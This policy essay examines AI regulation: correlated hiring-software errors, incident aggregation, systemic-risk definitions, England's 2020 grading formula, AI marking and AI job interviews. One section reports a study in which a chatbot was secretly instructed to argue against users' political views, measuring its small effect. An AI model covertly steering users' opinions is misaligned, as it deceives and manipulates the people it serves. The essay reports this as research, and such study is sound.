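
### When every employer makes the same mistake

Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the mistakes are independent, the number of people shut out of every job is

100,000 × 0.2^10 ≈ 0.01,

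so it will almost certainly be nobody. If all ten employers use the same software with the same pass mark, they all reject the same people, and the number is 100,000 × 0.2 = 20,000.

Either way, each employer's error rate is 20% and the total is 200,000 wrongful rejections. An auditor who tested the employers separately would find no difference, and neither would one who added up the rejections. With the shared software, though, 20,000 people receive ten wrongful rejections each and everyone else receives none. If five employers used one screener and five used another whose mistakes were unrelated, the number of people wrongly rejected by all ten would fall to 4,000.

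Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can hurt employers too. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate, and the firms take turns, in random order, to hire the best person left on their list. Using the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, yet the two hires together can be worse than if both firms had used their own judgement. This is because the second firm hires the runner-up from a list whose errors already affected the first choice, whereas its own ranking would have been independent of those errors. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids the problem. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*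 (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. However, overall welfare can stay high even if the same people are rejected every time.

To measure that, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compare the share of people whom every decision-maker fails with the share one would expect by chance:

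H = observed share ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k),

where f₁ to f_k are the failure rates of the k decision-makers. If failures coincide only by chance, H is 1. For the ten employers with shared software it is 0.2 ÷ 0.2^10, or almost two million. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model, and depended on how developers had adapted it.

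*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) was the first large measurement of hiring software in real use. It covered about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all of which screened candidates with online games from one vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. If its decisions had been independent, its average rejection rate of 41.8% would have led to about 3% being rejected from all four. Of those who applied for ten positions, it rejected 4% from all ten, compared with well under 0.1% expected by chance. The vendor reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could hurt their applications for almost a year.

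Applying more widely would have helped. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But people would have had to apply for about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

These figures do not show how many rejections were mistakes. The researchers had no separate measure of ability, and some applicants may have been rejected for every job because they were unsuited to all of them. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, where rejection by every employer was about as common as chance predicts. However, those applications were designed to be equally attractive, which removes the most innocent reason for employers to reject the same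 people, that some applicants are weaker than others.

Pooling data can also hide harm. Across all positions, the software selected Black applicants at 90% of the rate for white applicants, which passes the four-fifths test. When the researchers tested each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of the applications from Black applicants. A regulator therefore needs data on individual positions as well as data on how the same people fare across employers.

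Employers that buy products from different suppliers may still make similar mistakes if those products use language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. The paper simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

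Some of this agreement comes from the last stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models, in versions from before and after that stage, choose between invented applicants in 76 occupations. The later versions were better at choosing people whose skills fitted the job. But the share of applicants rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and in the later versions it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups, mainly because of age. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants, but the average change was only 3.6%, which need not make any single model fail the four-fifths test.

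Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. The calculation with ten employers assumes a fixed pass mark, but employers with vacancies usually fill them. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether or not the firms share a ranking, because the runner-up at one firm can be the first choice at the next. A shared ranking changes only who those ten are, and it may make discrimination easier to find, since there is one ranking to inspect. Kim and colleagues found some support for this view. When each simulated firm had a single vacancy to fill, the applicants who got jobs liked them better if the firms all used the same model.

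This is a good reply to anyone who thinks shared software would put 20,000 more people out of work. It is less convincing for loans, because a bank can lend to everyone who meets its standard, so a shared error does reduce the number of borrowers. It also covers only one round of hiring. With separate rankings, someone who is unlucky this year may do better next year, but someone the shared ranking wrongly puts last will be among the ten every time.

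An employer cannot detect any of this from its own records because it sees only its own applicants, even if it meets all its duties under the EU's Annex III. US employers' annual workforce reports don't help either, because they contain only anonymous totals. The 2026 pymetrics study proposes that agencies use their investigative powers to get data from the vendors, who can often see how the same person fared at several companies.

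### Small effects on millions of people

Both kinds of rule can also miss a harm that is tiny for each person, such as political persuasion. If a company told its chatbot to favour one side of a debate, no user would lose a job or a loan. California's SB 53 would not apply to this either, however many opinions changed, because the law covers only deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But such survey experiments may overstate the danger, because most of them pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds, which people seldom do otherwise.

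Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to measure persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot, paid American voters to use it, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then divided 3,160 of the voters into groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with one that argued openly. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points.

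After five weeks, only a third of the covert chatbot's users had come across its argument, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to create more openings. Even then, 40% never encountered it. More exposure to the argument didn't seem to increase its effect, since people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings encountered it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed an argument harder might lose customers.

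This result can't be reliably scaled up to an electorate. If 10 million voters used such a chatbot, a shift of 1 point would be 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close contest. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from 160,000 votes lost to 370,000 gained. (A more sensitive index of three questions did show a very small shift towards the chatbot's side.) The researchers also counted survey answers as votes, though nobody cast one. And the chatbot argued with supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, whereas a company trying to swing an election would push everyone the same way.

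The experiment provides even less evidence about candidates. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. Payments and suggested topics probably also created more openings than ordinary use would. On the other hand, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive. People may also start to discuss politics with chatbots more often. Elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. No one can estimate from this experiment how many votes a chatbot could change, but the researchers warn that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

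A regulator could at least forbid secret instructions. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), deals with the cumulative effects of systems that break no law. European rules mostly apply when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual, but recommendation, ranking and nudging can gradually change how a whole population behaves. For example, a shopping assistant might list large sellers slightly ahead of small ones. Each buyer would lose a few cents at most, while new sellers might find it impossible to reach customers. The Board points out that ranking systems can keep firms out of a foreign market much as a trade barrier does.

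The Board wants better access to data, better tools for assessing risk and stronger enforcement of existing laws. It does not ask for new legislation. That order seems sensible, because a plausible mechanism does not show how large an effect is. Covert persuasion also had a plausible mechanism, but its measured effect was about a tenth that of one open conversation. Anyone who multiplies a small effect by millions of users should first measure it in ordinary use, including how often people encounter it.

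### A general-purpose assistant that screens applicants

Rules based on a system's purpose work only if someone has decided what the system is for. An assistant that drafts letters and summarises reports will also rank job applicants if a manager pastes in their CVs. Such use may already be common. Bone and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 62% of companies used AI for hiring, though the figure includes specialised hiring software.

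The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems presume that such an assistant is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for many purposes and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Its intended purpose then includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. To avoid the presumption, the provider must describe the limits clearly, specifically and consistently across all its materials, including the instructions, contracts and advertising.

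A firm with 30 employees might ask an assistant to pick the best ten of 200 applicants. If the provider sells the assistant for any kind of office work, it is a high-risk system, and the provider has duties such as checking it for bias. If the provider has excluded hiring in all its materials, the assistant is not high-risk, but the firm has changed its purpose by using it for hiring. Under the Act, a deployer that makes a system high-risk in this way can take on a provider's duties. The firm would then have to document and test a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

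Somebody is therefore responsible in either case, but the applicants may not be much safer. Excluding hiring takes only a few sentences, while complying with the high-risk rules takes far more work, so most providers have a reason to exclude it. Few small firms will realise that they have become providers. If companies did not write exclusions, the rule would be too broad, because almost every general assistant would be high-risk for policing and asylum as well as for hiring, whatever its customers did with it. An exclusion would protect applicants better if the provider had to enforce it, for instance by making the assistant decline to rank them.

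Informal use also makes correlated errors harder to find. If thousands of small firms screen job applicants with the same two or three assistants, the firms don't know they share a screener, and no vendor has a list of the employers who use its assistant for hiring.

### Incidents that look minor one at a time

Incident reports could reveal problems that nobody foresaw, but only if someone puts related reports together. If an update made a health chatbot recommend slightly too much of a common medicine, 6,000 people might each feel ill for a day. No single case would be serious enough to report, but together they would add up to 6,000 days of illness from one fault, and the fault would continue until somebody fixed it.

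*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the reporting rules in both the EU AI Act and SB 53, as the law stood in April 2026, assess events individually and give no working method for combining them. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to combine technology failures that have the same root cause. Its thresholds, which include 100,000 affected clients and losses of more than €100,000, are also far below the level of a catastrophe.

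The paper proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, including one that groups incidents by cause, and tries them on ten cases. In one case, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on the paper's five-point severity scale, while the whole episode might rate 4 or 5. The paper records this case as one that the criteria caught, but it also reports that the episode did not reach the required level 4 in any single category of harm when scored against numerical descriptions. The result therefore depended partly on the judgement of the assessors, who were testing criteria they had written themselves.

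Grouping does not help with harm that doesn't occur as distinct events. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, since it has no beginning and no single incident to investigate. They suggest monitoring it as banks monitor fraud, by measuring the usual rate and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally. OpenAI and Anthropic now use different categories, so companies would first have to agree on what to count and then monitor it continuously.

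The figure of 500,000 does not show that ChatGPT made anybody ill, since many of these people would have had the same symptoms without it. Watching for changes in the rate partly solves this problem. If the rate doubled soon after the release of a new model and stayed level among users of other chatbots, that would be good evidence that the model was causing harm. But if a product was already doing harm when monitoring began, the usual rate would include that harm. A regulator would therefore also need an alarm for when the rate crosses a fixed level, which Gomez and colleagues would allow.

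### A wider definition of systemic risk

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) proposes redefining systemic risk so that the law covers many of these harms. The EU AI Act limits systemic risk to risks that are tied to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on the model.

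They object most strongly to the link with advanced models. Older or smaller models can also discriminate or produce false information on a large scale, and some faults become rarer as models improve. In one study they cite, the rate of false information fell from 40% with GPT-3.5 to 29% with GPT-4, though both models are now long out of date. A model can also stop counting as systemic because a competitor releases a better one, even if its use doesn't change. The EU's Code of Practice has a related gap. Its list of specified risks covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not discrimination, although companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

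Hacker and colleagues propose judging a risk by four criteria: how large and widespread the damage could be, whether society suffers a collective harm beyond the sum of individual losses, whether the harm is hard to reverse, and whether connections between systems could spread it unpredictably. They also consider harms that don't come from one model alone. Several models can fail in the same way, as the ones that became biased against older applicants did. A platform can amplify what a model produces, as X did with Grok's images, and an institution such as a police force can build a model's errors into its routine decisions.

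They think the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already handles systemic risk better. It imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess risks including those to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, and the law explicitly mentions discrimination. A platform with enough users stays covered no matter how old its technology is. But the Act applies to an AI model only when it is part of a platform or search engine.

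A trigger based on the number of users suits persuasion, where the harm grows with the audience, but it does not suit hiring software. The vendor pymetrics assessed 3.4 million applicants worldwide in four years, so it would never have come close to a threshold of 45 million users a month. A vendor of that size could still screen most of the applicants for entry-level jobs in one industry or city. The harm to a person looking for work there depends on how many of the available employers use the same vendor, which a count of users does not measure.

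The main objection to a wider definition is that nobody could apply it consistently. Hacker and colleagues review critics who make the same objection to existing laws. Lawyers, engineers and social scientists can model the same risk in incompatible ways, and no one has a principled method for choosing between them. A vague list leaves regulators open to political pressure and lets companies negotiate over what they must do. Companies may also produce long assessments that give the appearance of control but change nothing, which some critics call "risk theatre".

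Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the test for which models the law covers. Lawmakers could recognise that a small model can do systemic harm and still limit the duties to models above a certain size or capability, or to large companies, to spare small firms and reduce the work of enforcement. This would be more accurate than the present Act, which implies that other models carry no systemic risk. It would also address the worry that the law would suddenly apply to thousands of companies.

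It does not specify what a covered company should do, though. The paper applies its four criteria to discrimination, false information and environmental damage, and all three qualify as systemic when widespread. The criteria exclude isolated cases, such as ChatGPT falsely connecting a Norwegian man with the murder of children. But a definition that includes every large problem does little to help a company decide which to deal with first. And if lawmakers limited the duties by computing power, a small hiring vendor would again be exempt under any definition.

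A wider definition would be more workable if each harm on the list had its own trigger and measurement. The rule could cover a hiring vendor based on its share of employers in a labour market, and require it to report how many applicants every one of its clients had rejected. It could cover a chatbot company based on its number of users, and require it to report how often its product raised political subjects without being asked. Outsiders could check those figures against the companies' records, which they cannot do with a statement that a product's risk to society is moderate.

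## What to do when the two kinds of threshold disagree

It is possible to meet both thresholds in many cases where they seem to conflict. A bank can explain its loan refusals while the developer of the model it uses tests whether that model could help someone make a weapon. Doing both costs more than doing one, but neither duty prevents the other. The thresholds conflict only when meeting one means doing worse by the other. For example, the method with the best overall results might be impossible to justify to some of the people it is used to judge, or a ban that protects a few applicants might keep many others from getting a job.

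### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the pandemic closed England's schools, and the government cancelled that summer's exams. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to give each student a grade in each subject. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) describes this as the grade the student would most likely have achieved if teaching had continued. Teachers also ranked their students in each subject.

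The teachers graded generously. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reports that 37.7% of their grades for A-levels, the exams English students usually take at 18, were in the top two bands. According to Schools Week's *A level results 2020* (2020), Ofqual called the teachers' grades "optimistic" and thought they would probably have made the national results "implausibly high". Inflated grades are also unfair, because students with strict teachers lose out to those with lenient ones and universities cannot compare applicants from different years.

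The exam boards therefore used a formula to adjust the grades. Ofqual's *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) explains that the formula treated each subject in each school separately, using the school's past results and how its current students' earlier attainment compared with that of previous students. Suppose a school's 20 chemistry students usually earn two A grades in total, and this year's group did about as well in earlier exams as previous groups. The formula would then allow about two A grades. If the teacher had recommended five students for an A, those ranked third to fifth would get a B, however well they might have done in the exam.

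Students received their results on 13 August. The boards had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades, or about 281,000, and raised just over 2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but Schools Week reported that 3.3% of all grades fell by two steps and 0.2% by three, or about 25,000 in total. The share of grades in the top two bands dropped to 27.6%, still 2.4 percentage points higher than the year before.

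Nationally, the formula did what Ofqual wanted. But each student's grade depended partly on how other people had performed in earlier years, and a gifted student at a school with poor results had no way to show that she was an exception. She could object to this even if the formula was more accurate on average than the teachers. Nobody can check whether it was, because the exams never took place.

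Critics also said that the formula hurt poorer students most. The share of grades at C or above fell by 10.42 percentage points for the poorest group and 8.34 points for the best-off, according to Schools Week. Ofqual said it had found no evidence of bias, and its *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the adjustments were similar across social groups and, in the top two bands, larger for better-off students. Both sets of figures can be right, because which group lost more depends on the grade. Neither shows how many students in any group got a lower grade than they deserved, because both measure the change from the teachers' grades, which may have been more generous to some groups than to others.

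Students could appeal or sit an exam in the autumn, but many university places depended on the August results. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual dropped the formula. Students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

The reversal resolved the complaints of everyone whose grade the formula had lowered. It also raised the share of top grades to at least the 37.7% that Ofqual had found implausible, which disadvantaged people such as applicants from other years who were competing with the class of 2020. Some of them may have lost a university place, a harm as serious as any the reversal corrected, but nobody could identify them.

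The boards might have avoided part of this conflict by using the formula only to find schools whose grades looked too generous, and reviewing students' work before lowering any grade. They could hardly have done that for 281,000 grades in a few weeks, but checking the 25,000 largest reductions would have been more realistic.

### What AI may do in marking now

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Its rules define an assessor as "a person", as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* points out. Ofqual (2024) also cites the risk of bias, inaccuracy and unexplained marks, but allows AI to complement human marking and check its quality. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) calls AI promising for checking marks and training examiners but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes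 marking. Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, but its approach remains the same, according to the notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

This rule would probably not have stopped the 2020 formula, because it covers the marking of students' work and there were no scripts to mark that year. Ofqual also distinguishes AI, which can adapt and act without a person, from statistical methods that people specify in advance. As with credit scoring, the method makes no difference to the person harmed, so a rule meant to protect students should cover both kinds of method.

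The ban could also cost students accuracy, as in the earlier example where human examiners got 2% of 100,000 grades wrong and an AI marker got 1% wrong. But the use that Ofqual permits could do better than either. Suppose an examiner and the AI each mark every script, and a second examiner re-marks the ones on which they disagree. If their mistakes are unrelated and the second examiner is always right, a wrong grade can survive only where both went wrong:

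0.02 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 20 candidates.

The second examiner would have about 3,000 scripts to re-mark. Students do better both individually and in total, but the exam board saves no examiners' time. Assuming that the AI and the examiner make unrelated mistakes is optimistic, though. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, notes that systems trained on human marks can learn the examiners' biases, in which case both would often make the same mistake.

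Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking under the right conditions, but says that it should require more evidence as the stakes and the AI's influence on the result increase. A good enough system could therefore overcome the objection about accuracy, but it might still be unable to give reasons for its marks. Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* reports that Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark.

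### When blocking a system does harm

The best evidence on what might be lost by banning AI in hiring comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a study of a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 choose. The AI asked questions from the same guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every group, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

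The company's recruiters had mostly expected the AI's interviews to be worse. The results for applicants who had no choice of interviewer were:

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

If the applicants in the AI group had done only as well as those in the human group, about 320 fewer of them would have had a job after a month. Recruiters gave higher scores to people the AI had interviewed, more likely because the AI gathered more useful information than because the recruiters simply lowered their standards. The median AI interview covered nine topics, while the median human interview covered five. Among people who accepted an offer, 73% of the AI group started work, compared with 69% of the human group, and in the 2026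 version of their paper Jabarian and Henkel report no fall in the productivity of those hired.

The 320 jobs may overstate the gain to society. This company hired anyone above a certain standard because its clients always needed staff, so an offer to one applicant did not take a job from another. An employer with ten vacancies would still hire only ten people. The evidence also comes from a single company filling entry-level jobs, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

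The experiment is evidence against requiring a human to ask the questions. It provides very little evidence about letting AI choose whom to hire, because people made every decision. A rule that required only that a human make the decision would have permitted the whole experiment. The EU's AI Act would have permitted it too, even if such interview software counted as high-risk.

Some people also did badly, which the averages don't show. The system failed in 7% of the AI interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. Someone whose call breaks down may lose a job for reasons unrelated to her ability, but the company can fix this cheaply by offering her a human interview. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. They had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person, so recruiters might come to treat choosing the AI as a bad sign. The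 company could prevent that by hiding from recruiters which applicants had made a choice, as it already did for applicants who interviewed remotely.

Someone who judges a policy by people's prospects beforehand should accept the AI interviewer if it improves every applicant's chances. The published averages can't show that it does, because if the speech recognition made more errors with a regional accent, applicants with that accent could be worse off even while the overall offer rate rose. Jabarian and Henkel did find that reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30% with the AI, but only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it.

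Applicants may also bear burdens that an employer's figures leave out. *Better Together* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) reports two field experiments on a recruitment platform. Candidates shortlisted with the help of an AI interview passed the final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from CVs alone, though the estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points. 75% of the candidates invited to the AI interview never completed it. Aka and Palikot think completion mainly reflects how motivated people are to find work, and conclude that such interviews shift the burden of screening from firms to applicants. A regulator adding up harms and benefits should count the time applicants spend on these interviews, along with the jobs lost by people who dropped out for other reasons, such as having nowhere quiet to talk.

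Human review can make a rejection easier to accept. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites two studies in which applicants thought more highly of an employer if a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. Their higher opinion does not mean the managers corrected any mistakes.

### Explanations and secrecy

Safeguards can conflict even when the limits do not. People need reasons for the decisions made about them, and auditors need records, but a developer that published exactly how its model helped testers plan an attack would be helping attackers. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact their published documents to protect public safety or cybersecurity, as long as they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text.

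Usually the two demands concern different facts. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool wants to know what counted against her, not whether the underlying model can design a virus. Both demands can therefore apply to a frontier model without conflict.

The difficult case is a decision about a person that is also a security measure. Suppose a developer offers its best biology model only to vetted researchers and turns one away because her requests resemble those of people who have tried to misuse it. She may lose months of work, and she cannot defend herself without knowing which requests led to the refusal. But if the developer tells every rejected applicant, a real attacker will learn what to avoid. Exam boards would face a milder version of this problem if they used software to detect cheating, since the evidence an accused student needs could teach others how to avoid detection.

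The developer can limit the damage by giving different people different amounts of information. It can tell the researcher the general ground for the refusal and let her correct factual errors, such as being confused with someone of the same name. An independent reviewer with security clearance can see the full record and overturn the decision. This is worse for the researcher than seeing the evidence herself, so the developer should have to show that each detail it withholds would help an attacker, and it should not be allowed to withhold an error rate just because the figure is embarrassing.

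Sometimes the developer cannot explain the system's decision. Ofqual warns that even experts may struggle to say how an AI system arrived at a mark, and Williamson adds that the techniques for explaining these systems can give misleading answers. Such a developer might find it convenient to claim that its reasons are secret. Requiring it to give them to the reviewer in confidence would show whether it has an explanation.

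### Whether the two agendas compete for attention

Some critics think that concern about catastrophes distracts people from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this editorial.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. All participants were American except for half of those in one experiment, who were British. Each participant read five headlines about AI destroying humanity, five about present harms such as bias, five about AI's benefits, or, in the control group, none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

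In the first and third experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose slightly. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. Participants in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

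This is good evidence that reading about one danger does not make people dismiss the other. It is weaker evidence about politics, because reading five headlines once is unlike years of news coverage, and the experiments did not measure how legislators spend their time. If public attention is scarce, catastrophe seems the more likely of the two dangers to be neglected. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

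The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument but later withdrew it. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he separates the effect on individual opinions from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for laws. He thinks events have confirmed neither worry. He also thinks the two camps have often benefited from each other's work since the US executive order of 2023, though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate.

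The laws of 2025 and 2026 do not clearly contradict him, because the legislatures that adopted rules on catastrophes were not the ones that postponed or repealed other rules. California and New York adopted catastrophe rules, while the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems and Colorado repealed its first AI Act. Colorado's legislators were responding to complaints about cost and complexity, and they did not pass a catastrophe law in exchange for the Act. California advanced both kinds of rule together. Regulations from its Civil Rights Council on automated hiring systems took effect on 1 October 2025, two days after Newsom signed SB 53.

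The EU comes closer to a trade-off, because a single law contains both sets of duties and only those for high-risk systems were delayed. But the official reason for the delay was late preparation. That is plausible, because the delayed duties needed standards for many kinds of products, while the duties for the most powerful models needed a code of practice for a few companies.

The number of companies affected may explain much of the pattern. SB 53 applies to a few very large developers, while a law on hiring software applies to every employer that uses it, including small firms that can tell their representatives what it will cost them. Ideology also matters. The Trump administration opposed Colorado's anti-discrimination duties but forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models, and officials would probably have done both even with unlimited time.

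If the two kinds of rule were really competing, there would be other evidence, such as a legislator giving up a hiring rule to win votes for a catastrophe rule, or an agency moving staff from one to the other. Four jurisdictions are too few to rule out competition, but coincidence and ordinary resistance to costly rules explain the record better. Competition is more plausible within a regulator after the laws have passed. If an office's 20 technical specialists all spend the summer reading reports on frontier models, nobody is left to inspect CV screeners.

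### Which threshold should govern

| Case | What should govern |
|---|---|
| A system is accurate on average but ignores evidence about particular people | Individual stakes, unless checking their cases would delay everyone too long |
| A ban would cost many people a benefit, and a person still makes the decision | Total benefit, after a check for groups that lose |
| A frontier model mostly does trivial tasks | Catastrophic harm |
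| A frontier model is also used for consequential decisions | Both, each for its own risk |
| A dangerous model would greatly help some people | Catastrophic harm for public release, individual stakes for restricted access |
| A security measure shuts someone out | Catastrophic harm for what to disclose, individual stakes for the right to a review |

The stakes for one person should set the limit in cases like the 2020 grades, because protecting the exceptions rarely means giving up the benefits to most people. An exam board can keep a formula that works for most students and examine the work of those it fits badly. If that review delayed all grades until October, every student could miss the start of the university year. In that case, the board should issue the grades on time, and universities should hold places for students whose grades are still under review.

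In the interview case, the experiment found a gain in jobs, which a ban would give up to protect applicants from a harm the experiment did not find. The answer would change if further testing showed that some group received fewer offers from AI interviews. The employer should then have to offer that group human interviews or fix the fault, and stop using the system if it could do neither.

A frontier model should be tested for catastrophic risk even if it has harmless uses, despite Newsom's objection to SB 1047. If customers also use it for hiring, it needs a separate fairness check. The remedies should differ too. A model that discriminates in hiring should lose that use but may keep the others, while one that gives expert help with weapons needs safeguards wherever people can reach it.

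The fifth case is the hardest, because people may die whether or not the model is released. Suppose a model could diagnose 2,000 patients whose doctors are baffled, but its public release would give terrorists real help with a pathogen. The catastrophe limit should govern public release, because a developer can widen access later but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Hospitals could still use the model as vetted customers, which would preserve most of the benefit to patients. Those with the most to lose from waiting should get access first. The danger may prove much smaller than regulators feared, so they should set a date for reviewing the restriction and say what evidence would justify lifting it.

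When a security measure shuts someone out, publishing the details could endanger people who had no part in the dispute, but a confidential review places little burden on the developer. The developer can therefore keep the details strictly secret from the public, as long as the reviewer can see everything and has the power to restore the person's access.

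## Setting a limit for each person and a limit for society together

Choosing which threshold to apply case by case leaves a lot to officials' judgement. Industrial safety regulators reduce this problem by setting two limits for the same hazardous plant, one on the risk to any single person and one on the chance of a large accident. The plant has to meet both, so it can pose a very low risk to each neighbour and still fail because the chance of killing hundreds of them at once is too high.

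The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, documents its version of this approach in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out an unacceptable risk whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. A broadly acceptable risk is small enough that HSE does not usually ask for further reductions. Tolerable risks fall between the two, and people live with them for the sake of some benefit. The operator must keep reducing a tolerable risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth.

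HSE bases the upper region on what it calls equity, the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In the other two regions it relies mainly on utility, comparing costs with benefits. The framework therefore partly satisfies both contractualists and people who add up harms. HSE combines the two ideas because a regulator who used only equity would often plan for worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, and one who used only utility would set no upper limit on the risk to any person.

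### The British limits

| Risk | HSE's boundary |
|---|---|
| A worker's yearly risk of death | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 |
| The same risk for a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 |
| The same risk for either | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| One accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

HSE describes these figures as guidelines to be used with common sense and says the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

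A low average risk can also hide a high risk to some people. The yearly risk of being killed by gas was about 1 in 1.5 million across the whole population, which is broadly acceptable. HSE nevertheless took action against landlords who skipped safety checks on heating, because their tenants, often young people, ran a much higher risk than average.

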